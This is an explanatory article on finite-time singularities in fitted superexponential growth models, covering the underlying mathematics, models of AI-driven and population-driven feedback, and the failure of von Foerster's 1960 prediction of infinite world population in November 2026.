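# Finite-time singularities in fitted superexponential growth models

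## Why does a fitted growth curve reach infinity at a finite date?

A finite-time singularity, or blowup, is the point at which a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite after a finite time. When researchers fit a growth model that has such a point to historical figures, they also get a calendar date for the blowup, called the singularity date and written t*. In the best-known example, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. Researchers have since derived singularity dates for world output, share prices and the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Populations and economies cannot become infinite, so hardly anyone takes such a date literally. Whether the date is informative in any other way depends on the fairly simple mathematics that produces it.

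### Doubling times

Linear, exponential and superexponential growth differ in how long each doubling takes. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so a quantity that takes 10 years to go from 1 to 2 needs another 20 to reach 4 and 40 more to reach 8. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so if the first doubling takes 10 years, every later one does too. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rises over time, so doubling times get shorter. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth in which the quantity is proportional to a negative power of the time left until a fixed date, so it becomes infinite on that date. In the simplest form, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

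The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and all take 10 years to double for the first time.

| Growth | Successive doubling times (years) | Level at year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 20, 40, 80 … | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.90 |
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 |

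The hyperbolic quantity is the lowest of the three for the first decade, then pulls away and reaches infinity at year 20. Its first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, add up to 20 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before year 20, and the quantity exceeds any finite number as that date approaches. Most of the growth happens so late that the quantity is only 20 times its starting level one year before the blowup, but about 7,300 times that level one day before.

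Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, describes economic history in terms of such doublings. The world economy produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Roodman points out that if a hyperbolic superexponential curve models that history well, it has the odd implication that output becomes infinite in finite time.

### The growth equation and its solution

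One equation covers all three rows of the table:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it rises, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = a·x^ε. The feedback exponent ε measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. With ε = 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. With ε = 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so doubling a population doubles its percentage growth rate. With ε = −1, dx/dt equals a and growth is linear.

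Two models explain why a growth rate might rise with the level. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, get ε = 1 by assuming that growth comes from interactions between pairs. A population of N members contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large, so dN/dt is proportional to N². Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start from the logistic equation, in which a population levels off at its carrying capacity. They then let the carrying capacity rise as a power of the population, since people invent tools, farming and vaccines. If it stays far enough above the population, the term that slows growth becomes negligible, leaving growth with a positive ε.

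To solve the equation, collect everything that contains x on one side:

x^(−1−ε) dx = a dt

Next, we integrate both sides from the starting time t₀ and level x₀ to a later time t. This adds up the time that each small rise in x takes.

[x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)] / ε = a·(t − t₀)

Rearranging gives

x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − ε·a·(t − t₀)

The right-hand side is a straight line. If ε is above zero, the line slopes downwards from a positive starting value, and so it must reach zero at some date. The left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of x, which can be zero only if x is infinite. The blowup therefore comes on the date at which the line reaches zero:

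t* = t₀ + 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε)

Since a·x₀^ε is the growth rate at the start, g₀, this becomes

t* = t₀ + 1/(ε·g₀)

The wait thus depends on two numbers only, the current growth rate and the feedback exponent. A quantity that grows at 3% a year with ε = 1 blows up in 33 years. With ε = 0.5 it takes 67 years. The full path follows from the same line:

x(t) = x₀·[(t* − t₀)/(t* − t)]^(1/ε)

The shrinking doubling times follow too. When x doubles, the growth rate a·x^ε is multiplied by 2^ε, so the wait that remains until t* is multiplied by 2^(−ε), and the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. If the first one takes d₀ years, the total is

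d₀·(1 + 2^(−ε) + 2^(−2ε) + …) = d₀/(1 − 2^(−ε))

If ε = 1 and the first doubling takes 10 years, the curve reaches infinity after 10/(1 − ½) = 20 years. Weaker feedback delays the blowup but does not prevent it. With the same first doubling time, the blowup comes after 34 years for ε = 0.5, about 149 years for ε = 0.1 and about 1,450 years for ε = 0.01.

The g₀ in the formula must be the growth rate at the starting moment. In the 20-year example, this is 5% a year, which gives a wait of 1/0.05 = 20 years. Because growth speeds up, the average rate over the first doubling is 6.9%, and using that figure would wrongly give a wait of 14 years.

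Johansen and Sornette stress that any positive power, however small, is enough for a blowup. They also call the singularity "movable", a mathematical term meaning that its date depends on the starting level as well as the equation. For example, with ε = 1 and the same constant a, doubling the starting population halves the time to the blowup.

Sources write the exponent in different ways. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on AI systems that help build better AI systems, uses r for 1 + ε. Johansen and Sornette use δ for ε, and the web article *End of the world in 2026?* uses k for 1/ε.

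### Two plots that straighten the curve

A hyperbola is hard to recognise by eye. According to *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016), such curves create the illusion of a slow phase followed by a separate fast one, perhaps with a third in between. Plotting 1/x instead of x avoids this illusion. When ε = 1, the solution above makes 1/x a straight line that falls to zero at t*, with no point at which to divide it into phases. Departures from hyperbolic growth are also easy to see, because the points leave the line.

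Physicists have long plotted the inverse of a quantity that goes to infinity, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. For example, the dielectric permittivity of some crystals, a measure of how strongly they respond to an electric field, goes to infinity at a certain temperature. Its inverse falls to zero in a straight line at that temperature, and a straight line is much easier to draw and extend.

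Forecasters of landslides and volcanic eruptions extend such lines in practice. Their Failure Forecast Method uses the rate X of a warning signal, such as ground movement. Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation*, write the underlying law as dX/dt = A·X^α, which is the growth equation with α = 1 + ε. Most volcanic observations give an α between 1.7 and 2.3, so ε is not far from 1, and forecasters usually plot 1/X, draw a line through the points and take the date at which it reaches zero as the estimated failure time. The ground never moves infinitely fast, but the slope may well give way or the volcano erupt near that date. The method sometimes fails. It assumes constant stress and temperature, and Bevilacqua and colleagues show that even fairly small random disturbances can shift the failure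 time considerably.

The plot of 1/x is straight only when ε = 1. When ε is smaller, the curve flattens as it nears zero, so a straight line through the early points reaches zero too soon. In the earlier example of a quantity growing at 3% a year with ε = 0.5, a line that continues the present slope of 1/x reaches zero in 33 years, half the true time of 67 years. When ε is above 1, the curve steepens as it nears zero, so the line reaches zero too late.

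Plotting the inverse of the growth rate avoids this. The formula for t* holds from any moment on the curve, not just the first one, so t* = t + 1/(ε·g) at every time t. Rearranged, this is

1/g = ε·(t* − t)

For any ε above zero, 1/g falls in a straight line with slope −ε and reaches zero at t*, so a single plot of 1/g against time gives both the strength of the feedback and the date of the singularity. The plot also distinguishes the three kinds of growth in the table, since 1/g is a horizontal line for exponential growth and a rising one for linear growth. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) recommends the same check for anyone who suspects from a graph that a growth rate is hyperbolic.

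Data usually consist of levels, so the analyst has to calculate growth rates from the differences between them, which magnifies any errors. If two population estimates a decade apart are each off by 2% in opposite directions, the growth rate between them is off by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is a large error for a population growing at 1%. In both plots, the crossing also lies beyond the last data point, so it has to be extrapolated.

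### What the formula settles before any data arrive

A curve of the form x = C/(t* − t)^(1/ε), with ε above zero, goes to infinity as t approaches t*. No choice of C, ε and t* gives a curve that levels off or keeps rising forever without a blowup. Fitting this formula therefore assumes a singularity, and the data determine only its date, which a better census or a longer series can change.

A more careful analyst can let ε take any value, including zero and below, so that the data help determine whether the curve blows up. This test is still not fully neutral, because exponential growth requires ε to be exactly zero, and a fit to noisy data almost never returns exactly zero. If the errors are equally likely to fall on either side, a truly exponential series will give a slightly positive ε, and therefore a singularity date, about half the time. For growth of 3% a year and an estimate of ε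 = 0.05, that date is 667 years ahead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that exponential growth looks like an improbable special case largely because of the assumption that dx/dt is a power of x. Under other assumptions, growth can be faster than exponential and still never blow up.

The choice of formula can rule a singularity out just as easily. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, observed that economists who model the growth of knowledge mostly seem to pick equations that cannot explode. In one case they required in advance that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor, traced backwards, shrink to zero at a finite date in the past. A positive ε violates the first condition and a negative ε the second, so exponential growth (ε = 0) was the only possible result, whatever the historical record looked like. Sandberg doubted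 that a model needs to hold for all time to be useful, and that seems right, since an equation that blows up in 2050 might still describe 1800 to 2000 very well.

The singularity also depends on the assumption that time is continuous. Bellina and colleagues point out that if growth happens in separate steps, the same model stays finite at every date. In the 20-year example, the continuous curve is infinite at year 20. If growth is instead added once a year, at a rate set by the level at the start of that year, the quantity reaches about 9.6 times its starting level by then.

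### Two meanings of "singularity"

In the mathematical sense used here, a function has a singularity at t* if it grows without bound as time approaches t*. The function is undefined at t* itself. After t*, the formula for ε = 1 gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population.

In discussions of AI, "singularity" usually has a different meaning. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a hypothetical turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up with. Several technology executives believe that this point has come. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A mathematical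 singularity is a single point with nothing after it, so nobody could be "in" one. The evidence Stripe gave Kahn was also of finite growth, a 50% rise in new sign-ups to its service in a year, which was its biggest jump ever.

This popular sense of "singularity" goes back largely to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that machines of greater than human intelligence would bring about a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on estimates of when it would match the brain, not on a fitted curve that reached infinity.

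Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, among them accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Only one was infinite progress in finite time, and Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who found it plausible. Sandberg complained that some critics take the technological singularity to involve a mathematical one and dismiss it as physically impossible, although machines could overtake people while every growth curve stayed finite. It is also a mistake to read a fitted t* as the date when superhuman AI arrives, because the growth equation contains no term for AI. The same equation also gives singularity dates when fitted to share prices.

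## Does all faster-than-exponential growth end in a singularity?

Faster-than-exponential growth does not always end in a singularity. It always does in the power-law equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), but other equations give growth that eventually overtakes every exponential and still stays finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the boundary between these two kinds of growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The boundary matters for fitted singularity dates because the two kinds can look the same for a long time.

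### The blowup condition

Let the speed of growth be any positive function of the level, dx/dt = f(x), so that the growth rate is f(x)/x. Ord counts growth as superexponential if f(x)/x rises above every fixed rate once x is large enough. (A growth rate that climbs from 3% towards a ceiling of 5% does not qualify. It settles into ordinary exponential growth and never blows up.)

Whether x becomes infinite depends on how long the climb takes. A small rise dx takes a time of dx/f(x), so the whole climb takes

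t* − t₀ = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the curve blows up at t*. If it is infinite, x still eventually passes every level, but there is no singularity date. For a power law, the integral gives the familiar wait of 1/(ε·g₀) until the singularity.

Two functions that rise only slightly faster than x itself fall on opposite sides of the line: x·log x and x·(log x)², where log is the natural logarithm and x starts above 1. Both are easier to solve in terms of u = log x, because du/dt is simply the growth rate, f(x)/x. For x·log x this gives du/dt = u. The logarithm of x therefore grows exponentially, and x follows a double exponential:

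x(t) = x₀^(e^t)

This is enormously fast, but finite at every t. For x·(log x)² we get du/dt = u², which is the growth equation with ε = 1. Now the logarithm grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at t*, taking x with it:

x(t) = e^(1/(t* − t))

Doubling times show the same contrast. Starting from x = 2, successive doublings under x·log x take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The nth takes roughly 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Under x·(log x)² the doublings take 0.72, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.07, and all of them together take 1.44. Doubling times shrink towards zero in both cases, so this shrinking alone does not imply a blowup.

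In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved several such equations with algebra software. He used 1 + log x in place of log x so that every curve could start at x = 1 with the same growth rate. The table adds the levels that four of these solutions reach.

| f(x) | Solution | Level at t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | Blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
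| x | e^t | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | none |
| x·(1 + log x) | e^(e^t − 1) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | none |
| x·(1 + log x)² | e^(t/(1 − t)) | 2.7 | 8,100 | about 10^43 | t = 1 |
| x² | 1/(1 − t) | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | t = 1 |

The last two curves become infinite at the same moment, but the one with the squared logarithm is vastly higher just before then. After reaching a high level x, the hyperbola takes another 1/x of a time unit to become infinite. The other curve takes 1/(1 + log x), which is longer, so it must reach that level earlier. A blowup therefore need not be hyperbolic, and a hyperbola fitted to a curve of another shape may give the wrong date even when that curve does have a singularity.

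Only a narrow range of growth laws is faster than exponential but avoids a singularity. Multiplying a growth rate of x·log x by log(log x) gives triple-exponential growth, still without a singularity. Any number of further nested logarithms can be added as factors with no singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces one.

Ord suggests that a real process could land in this narrow zone if, for example, there are x AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log x because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier proposed the same equation, and the *Singularity is Near Appendix* likewise attributes the extra logarithm to a network effect. Kurzweil also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, but that is a weak reason to prefer the double exponential, which would also soon outgrow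 any finite stock of resources. Ord accepts that even a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of this zone.

### People, ideas and the exponent ε

Economists chose the power law partly for convenience, but it also has a theoretical basis. Kremer (1993) derived it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* from two assumptions about the very long run. The first is that technology limits population. When farming improves, people multiply until income per head returns to the level where births and deaths balance. The second is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention costs no more to make if more people use it. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

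Under these assumptions, more people have more ideas, and those ideas support more people. The population's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so ε = 1. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, illustrate this with a population that rises from 10 million to 100 million. The larger population has ten times as many potential inventors, so its percentage growth rate is ten times as high. Since that rate applies to ten times as many people, the population adds 100 times as many people a year.

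Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that annual population growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The early figures are rough, and a good fit cannot show that inventors are the cause. Kremer's other test, which bears more directly on the mechanism, compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth.

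The assumption about inventors is generous, however, because it ignores the possibility that the easiest ideas come first. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer's simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0.

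With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth. If research effort grows at a steady n per cent a year, technology settles into exponential growth at λn/β per cent. In neither case is there a blowup. For that, technology must feed back into the research effort, as it does in Kremer's model through population. It could also do so through AI. If AI systems did all the research, and A measured how much AI labour a fixed stock of computer chips could supply, effort would be proportional to A. Putting L = C·A into Jones's equation, with C for the stock of chips, gives

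dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

so ε = λ − β. When A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. The curve blows up if λ is larger than β, and estimates for AI research leave room for either answer.

The human loop is more explosive for the same λ and β. Kremer also combined Jones's equation with a population limited by technology, which in the present notation gives ε = λ − s·β, where s is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of s. With s = 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people, so research effort rises faster than technology. If λ = β = 1, the human loop has ε = 2/3 and blows up, while the AI loop has ε = 0 and grows exponentially.

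### How long one trip round the loop takes

In all the equations so far, feedback is instantaneous, so an idea speeds up research as soon as someone has it. But children take years to grow into inventors, and AI companies take months to train a model. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that it mainly determines whether a blowup is possible.

Each trip adds a finite amount, so the quantity can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many trips fit in before then. This requires their durations to add up to a finite total. Trips that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … years add up to two years. Trips that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. If trips have a minimum duration, even one second, a blowup is impossible.

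The amount each trip adds matters much less. If infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, adding 1 per trip is enough for a blowup. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n of a time unit and multiplies the quantity A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a time unit and adds only 1/n, but the curve still blows up.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of a loop that shortens itself when he imagined AI systems taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. Since these systems run on the computers they improve, each doubling halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

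Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose that each generation lasts exactly one year and adds x² to x. Starting from 1, the quantity is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The average doubling time is 34 days in the fifth year and 17 days in the sixth, and it keeps falling towards zero. The quantity still remains finite at every date, while the continuous equation dx/dt = x², also starting from 1, reaches infinity after one year. Superexponential growth with a fixed generation time can never reach a singularity in finite time, although growth that avoids one is unusual in continuous equations.

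Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved a similar result for the AI version of Jones's equation. They suppose that an improvement takes a time D to deploy. Research effort then depends on the technology of a time D ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the technology of today:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·[k·A(t − D)]^λ

Here c and k are constants. The theorem states that any fixed delay D above zero removes the blowup, whatever the values of λ and β. The proof becomes simple if we write B for A^β. The factors that contain today's technology then cancel, leaving

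dB/dt = K·B(t − D)^(λ/β)

where K is another constant. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on what happened before the start, so B rises at a known, finite speed and is finite at the end. That period then determines the speed in the next one, and so on. B cannot become infinite in any of them.

The delay removes the finite-time singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. When λ is larger than β, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about λ/β in every period of length D, so A grows double-exponentially. With a delay of three months and Li and colleagues' illustrative value of λ/β = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months.

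The theorem does not cover systems with a second, instantaneous feedback channel or a shrinking delay. If AI also shortens the delay, and the delay falls to zero fast enough, the blowup returns. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it, but they would probably run out of improvements unless the model itself changed. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. If the generation time stopped falling while each trip around the loop still added the same percentage, superexponential growth would become exponential, but at a much higher rate than before.

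Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology is also limited, because people can multiply only so fast. The simple version of his model ignores this limit and lets population adjust at once to any advance in technology, which is a fair approximation while technology changes slowly. But the growth rate of technology keeps rising with population, so in the full model population eventually falls behind and income per head rises. Kremer assumes, in line with recent evidence, that population growth falls with income once people are rich enough. The same loop that produces hyperbolic population growth (ε = 1) for most of history therefore eventually slows it, instead of driving it to infinity.

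### What a limited record can show

An analyst who has only a series of figures may be unable to tell a curve with a singularity date from one without. The table takes the earlier hyperbola that blows up in year 20, x = 20/(20 − t), and compares it with a double exponential chosen to agree with it in years 0, 5 and 10:

x = exp[0.703·(e^(0.0686·t) − 1)]

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
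|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2.5 | 1.189 | 1.141 | 1.143 |
| 5 | 1.414 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 7.5 | 1.682 | 1.605 | 1.600 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.9 | infinite |
| 25 | 5.7 | 25 | – |

During the first decade, the double exponential and the hyperbola never differ by more than about 0.3%. Data accurate to 1% could rule out the exponential, which is 6% too high in year 5, but could not distinguish between the other two. They are so close because the hyperbola's growth rate is proportional to x, the double exponential's is a linear function of log x, and log x is nearly linear in x between 1 and 2. The two curves diverge only at higher values of x, beyond the end of the record.

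The plot of 1/g, which is straight for a hyperbola, helps only if the data are good enough to show a slight bend. For a double exponential, the plot flattens out and never reaches zero, but a straight line through the latest points still crosses zero. In this example the crossing is always 14.6 years ahead, so an analyst would predict a singularity in about year 25 if asked in year 10, and in about year 35 if asked in year 20. If the estimated date recedes as fast as time passes, that is a hint that the growth may have no singularity.

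Even among curves that end in a singularity, the choice of curve can move the date by decades. Korotayev and Malkov fitted two such curves, with ε = 1 and ε = 1/2, to estimates of population and gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, for the years 1 to 1973. The singularity dates were 1987 and 2006 for GWP, and 2014 and 2065 for population. All four fits explained more than 99% of the variation in the data, so a close fit doesn't guarantee the right date.

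In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) compared double exponentials with hyperbolas on six long data series covering the storage, transmission and processing of information. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), they could reject exponential growth in all six, and the hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential "more often than not". The first result is good evidence of acceleration, but the second is a weak basis for a singularity date because "more often than not" may mean only four of the six series.

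Detecting acceleration is easier, but it still takes a fair amount of data. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell accelerating from steady exponential growth with a 5% risk of error. If each improvement raises capability by 10% and ε is 0.39, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be.

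Finite data alone cannot show whether a blowup lies ahead, because the integral runs to infinity while the data stop at some level. The function f could equal x² up to the highest measured level and x·log x beyond it. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would follow e^(0.05·t²), which is slower than a double exponential and never becomes infinite. Ord therefore recommends also examining the feedback loop, especially how quickly and how far its generation time can fall.

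## What happened to the prediction of infinite population in November 2026?

World population was a little over 8 billion on Friday, 13 November 2026, and its growth rate had been falling for half a century. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist who worked on self-regulating systems, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had predicted in *Science* in November 1960 that the population would be infinite on that date. Their formula matched almost two thousand years of population history and stayed fairly close to the actual population for another three decades, so its failure is more instructive than the failure of a formula that fit the data badly.

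### The fit of 1960

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and can therefore form coalitions. In game theory terms, they saw flies as playing against one another and humanity as increasingly acting as a single player against nature. They reasoned that a larger coalition should be better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, so they assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of the population, which is the growth equation with a positive ε.

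They supposed that this dependence would be weak. Smith and Moore, in a teaching exercise on the paper, ask students whether the exponent really turned out to be small. It did not. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy others. They then used least squares, which minimises the squared distances between curve and data, and found

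N = 179 billion / (t* − t)^0.990, with t* = 2026.87

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot gave an uncertainty of ±5.50 years for the date and ±0.009 for the exponent. The exponent is 1/ε, so ε is about 1.01. The population estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% (root mean square), which is small for figures that reach back to the Roman Empire. But the good fit does not confirm the coalition argument, since Kremer's model of inventors also gives ε = 1.

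With these numbers, each doubling takes half the time left until t*. In 1960 the doubling time was about 34 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the same formula implies a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

### What was a joke and what was not

Von Foerster's choice of 13 November was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster chose the day because it was his birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the uncertainty runs from May 2021 to May 2032. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reprints part of a retrospective in *Science*, includes the *New York Times* account that von Foerster looked near the centre of the range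 for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th.

Heinz von Foerster, who made the prediction with two colleagues, did not expect the population to become infinite. *Time* reported in 1960 that he used the equation to draw attention to the trouble caused by ever-faster growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat that would keep the population constant by matching births to deaths. By the paper's estimate, this meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family.

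Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster and believes its larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. That fits von Foerster's other work, but the paper itself states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Von Foerster and his coauthors were also confident that technology would go on feeding people for at least three more generations. They have been right about food so far, though farmers have had to feed 8 billion people, not the 25 billion or more that the formula gives for 2020.

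### Charlemagne's forecast

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also claimed that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. As a share of the time then remaining, these errors are fairly steady, at about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon.

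If the claim is correct, world population stayed close to one curve for more than a thousand years, which would be remarkable. But that would be very little evidence that the date is accurate. The rulers' forecasts are close to the fitted date, which is itself a forecast and not an observed event. As long as a pattern lasts, observers in different centuries will extrapolate it to much the same date, and they will all be wrong when it breaks.

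Even the claim about the past is doubtful, because the paper shows no workings for the three figures and newer population estimates do not support them. Yakovenko fitted estimates going back to 10,000 BC and found two accelerating curves, with growth switching from one to the other around 1700. The earlier, slower curve reaches infinity in 3130, so a forecast by Elizabeth I based on these data would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years.

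The authors also ran their formula backwards, for fun, and it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the formula assumes people communicate with each other, which is meaningless that far back. They therefore accepted that the formula applies only to a limited part of the past, but nothing in its form marks a limit in the future.

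### The objections of 1961 and 1962

Demographers were annoyed, and *Science* printed several rounds of letters. Von Foerster caused some of the confusion himself. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) found from the archives that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter and had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

One objection was that the population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true and rules out the singularity, but it would not have helped predict when the curve would fail. The formula's doubling time does not fall to nine months until May 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The fastest actual doubling, from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987, took 37 years.

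The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to Slashdot. Dorn was too pessimistic about the formula, at least judging by population size.

"'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", also from 1962, was the authors' last contribution to the exchange. A projection is a statement of what follows from an assumption, whereas a forecast also commits its author to the assumption. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection in this sense, because the approach to infinity is conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". Counting people in 2026 therefore cannot refute it. But the claim to predict doomsday within ten years is a forecast, and so is any practical use of the date. Demographers projected births and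 deaths separately, which made their assumptions about family size visible, while the 1960 formula combined births and deaths into a single growth rate.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Papers from the following decades, listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, suggest that the formula was doing well. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's 1987 letter to the journal was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population in those years and later. Each growth rate is the average since the date in the row above.

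| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| July 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Mid-2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 1.2 |

Umpleby was right that the population in 1987 was larger than the formula predicted. It fell below the prediction only around 1993, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday, as MacEachern told Gibbs. In 2010, Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the data since 1960 no longer supported the model.

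The growth rates show that the formula failed well before the 1990s. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, while the formula required it to keep rising. From about the mid-1970s the population grew more slowly than the formula predicted, but by then it was about 12% above the formula's value, and this lead took almost two decades to disappear. In 1993 the formula still gave nearly the right population, but its growth rate of 3% a year was about double the true one. A plot of 1/g, the inverse of the growth rate, would have shown it rising from about 50 years in 1960–75 to 58 years in 1975–87, whereas hyperbolic growth requires it to fall.

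Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026) gives the most recent figure, a UN estimate of 8.2 billion people for 2025, and reports an increase of 800 million since 2015. At that pace, there were about 8.3 billion people on the predicted date, 13 November 2026.

### The break in the loop

The demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones, ended the acceleration. Death rates usually fall first. By 1960 better medicine, sanitation and food production had already lowered them in much of the world, while birth rates remained high, so growth was exceptionally fast. Birth rates then fell too. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) puts the global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

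The demographic transition thus explains why the population was ahead of the formula when Umpleby compared them in 1987, and why it later lost that lead. The population ran ahead because death rates had fallen and birth rates had not yet followed. The apparent confirmation of the formula was largely the first half of the same transition that ended the trend. In *Science*'s 2026 retrospective on the paper, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the failure a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", a description that fits the mid-twentieth century well.

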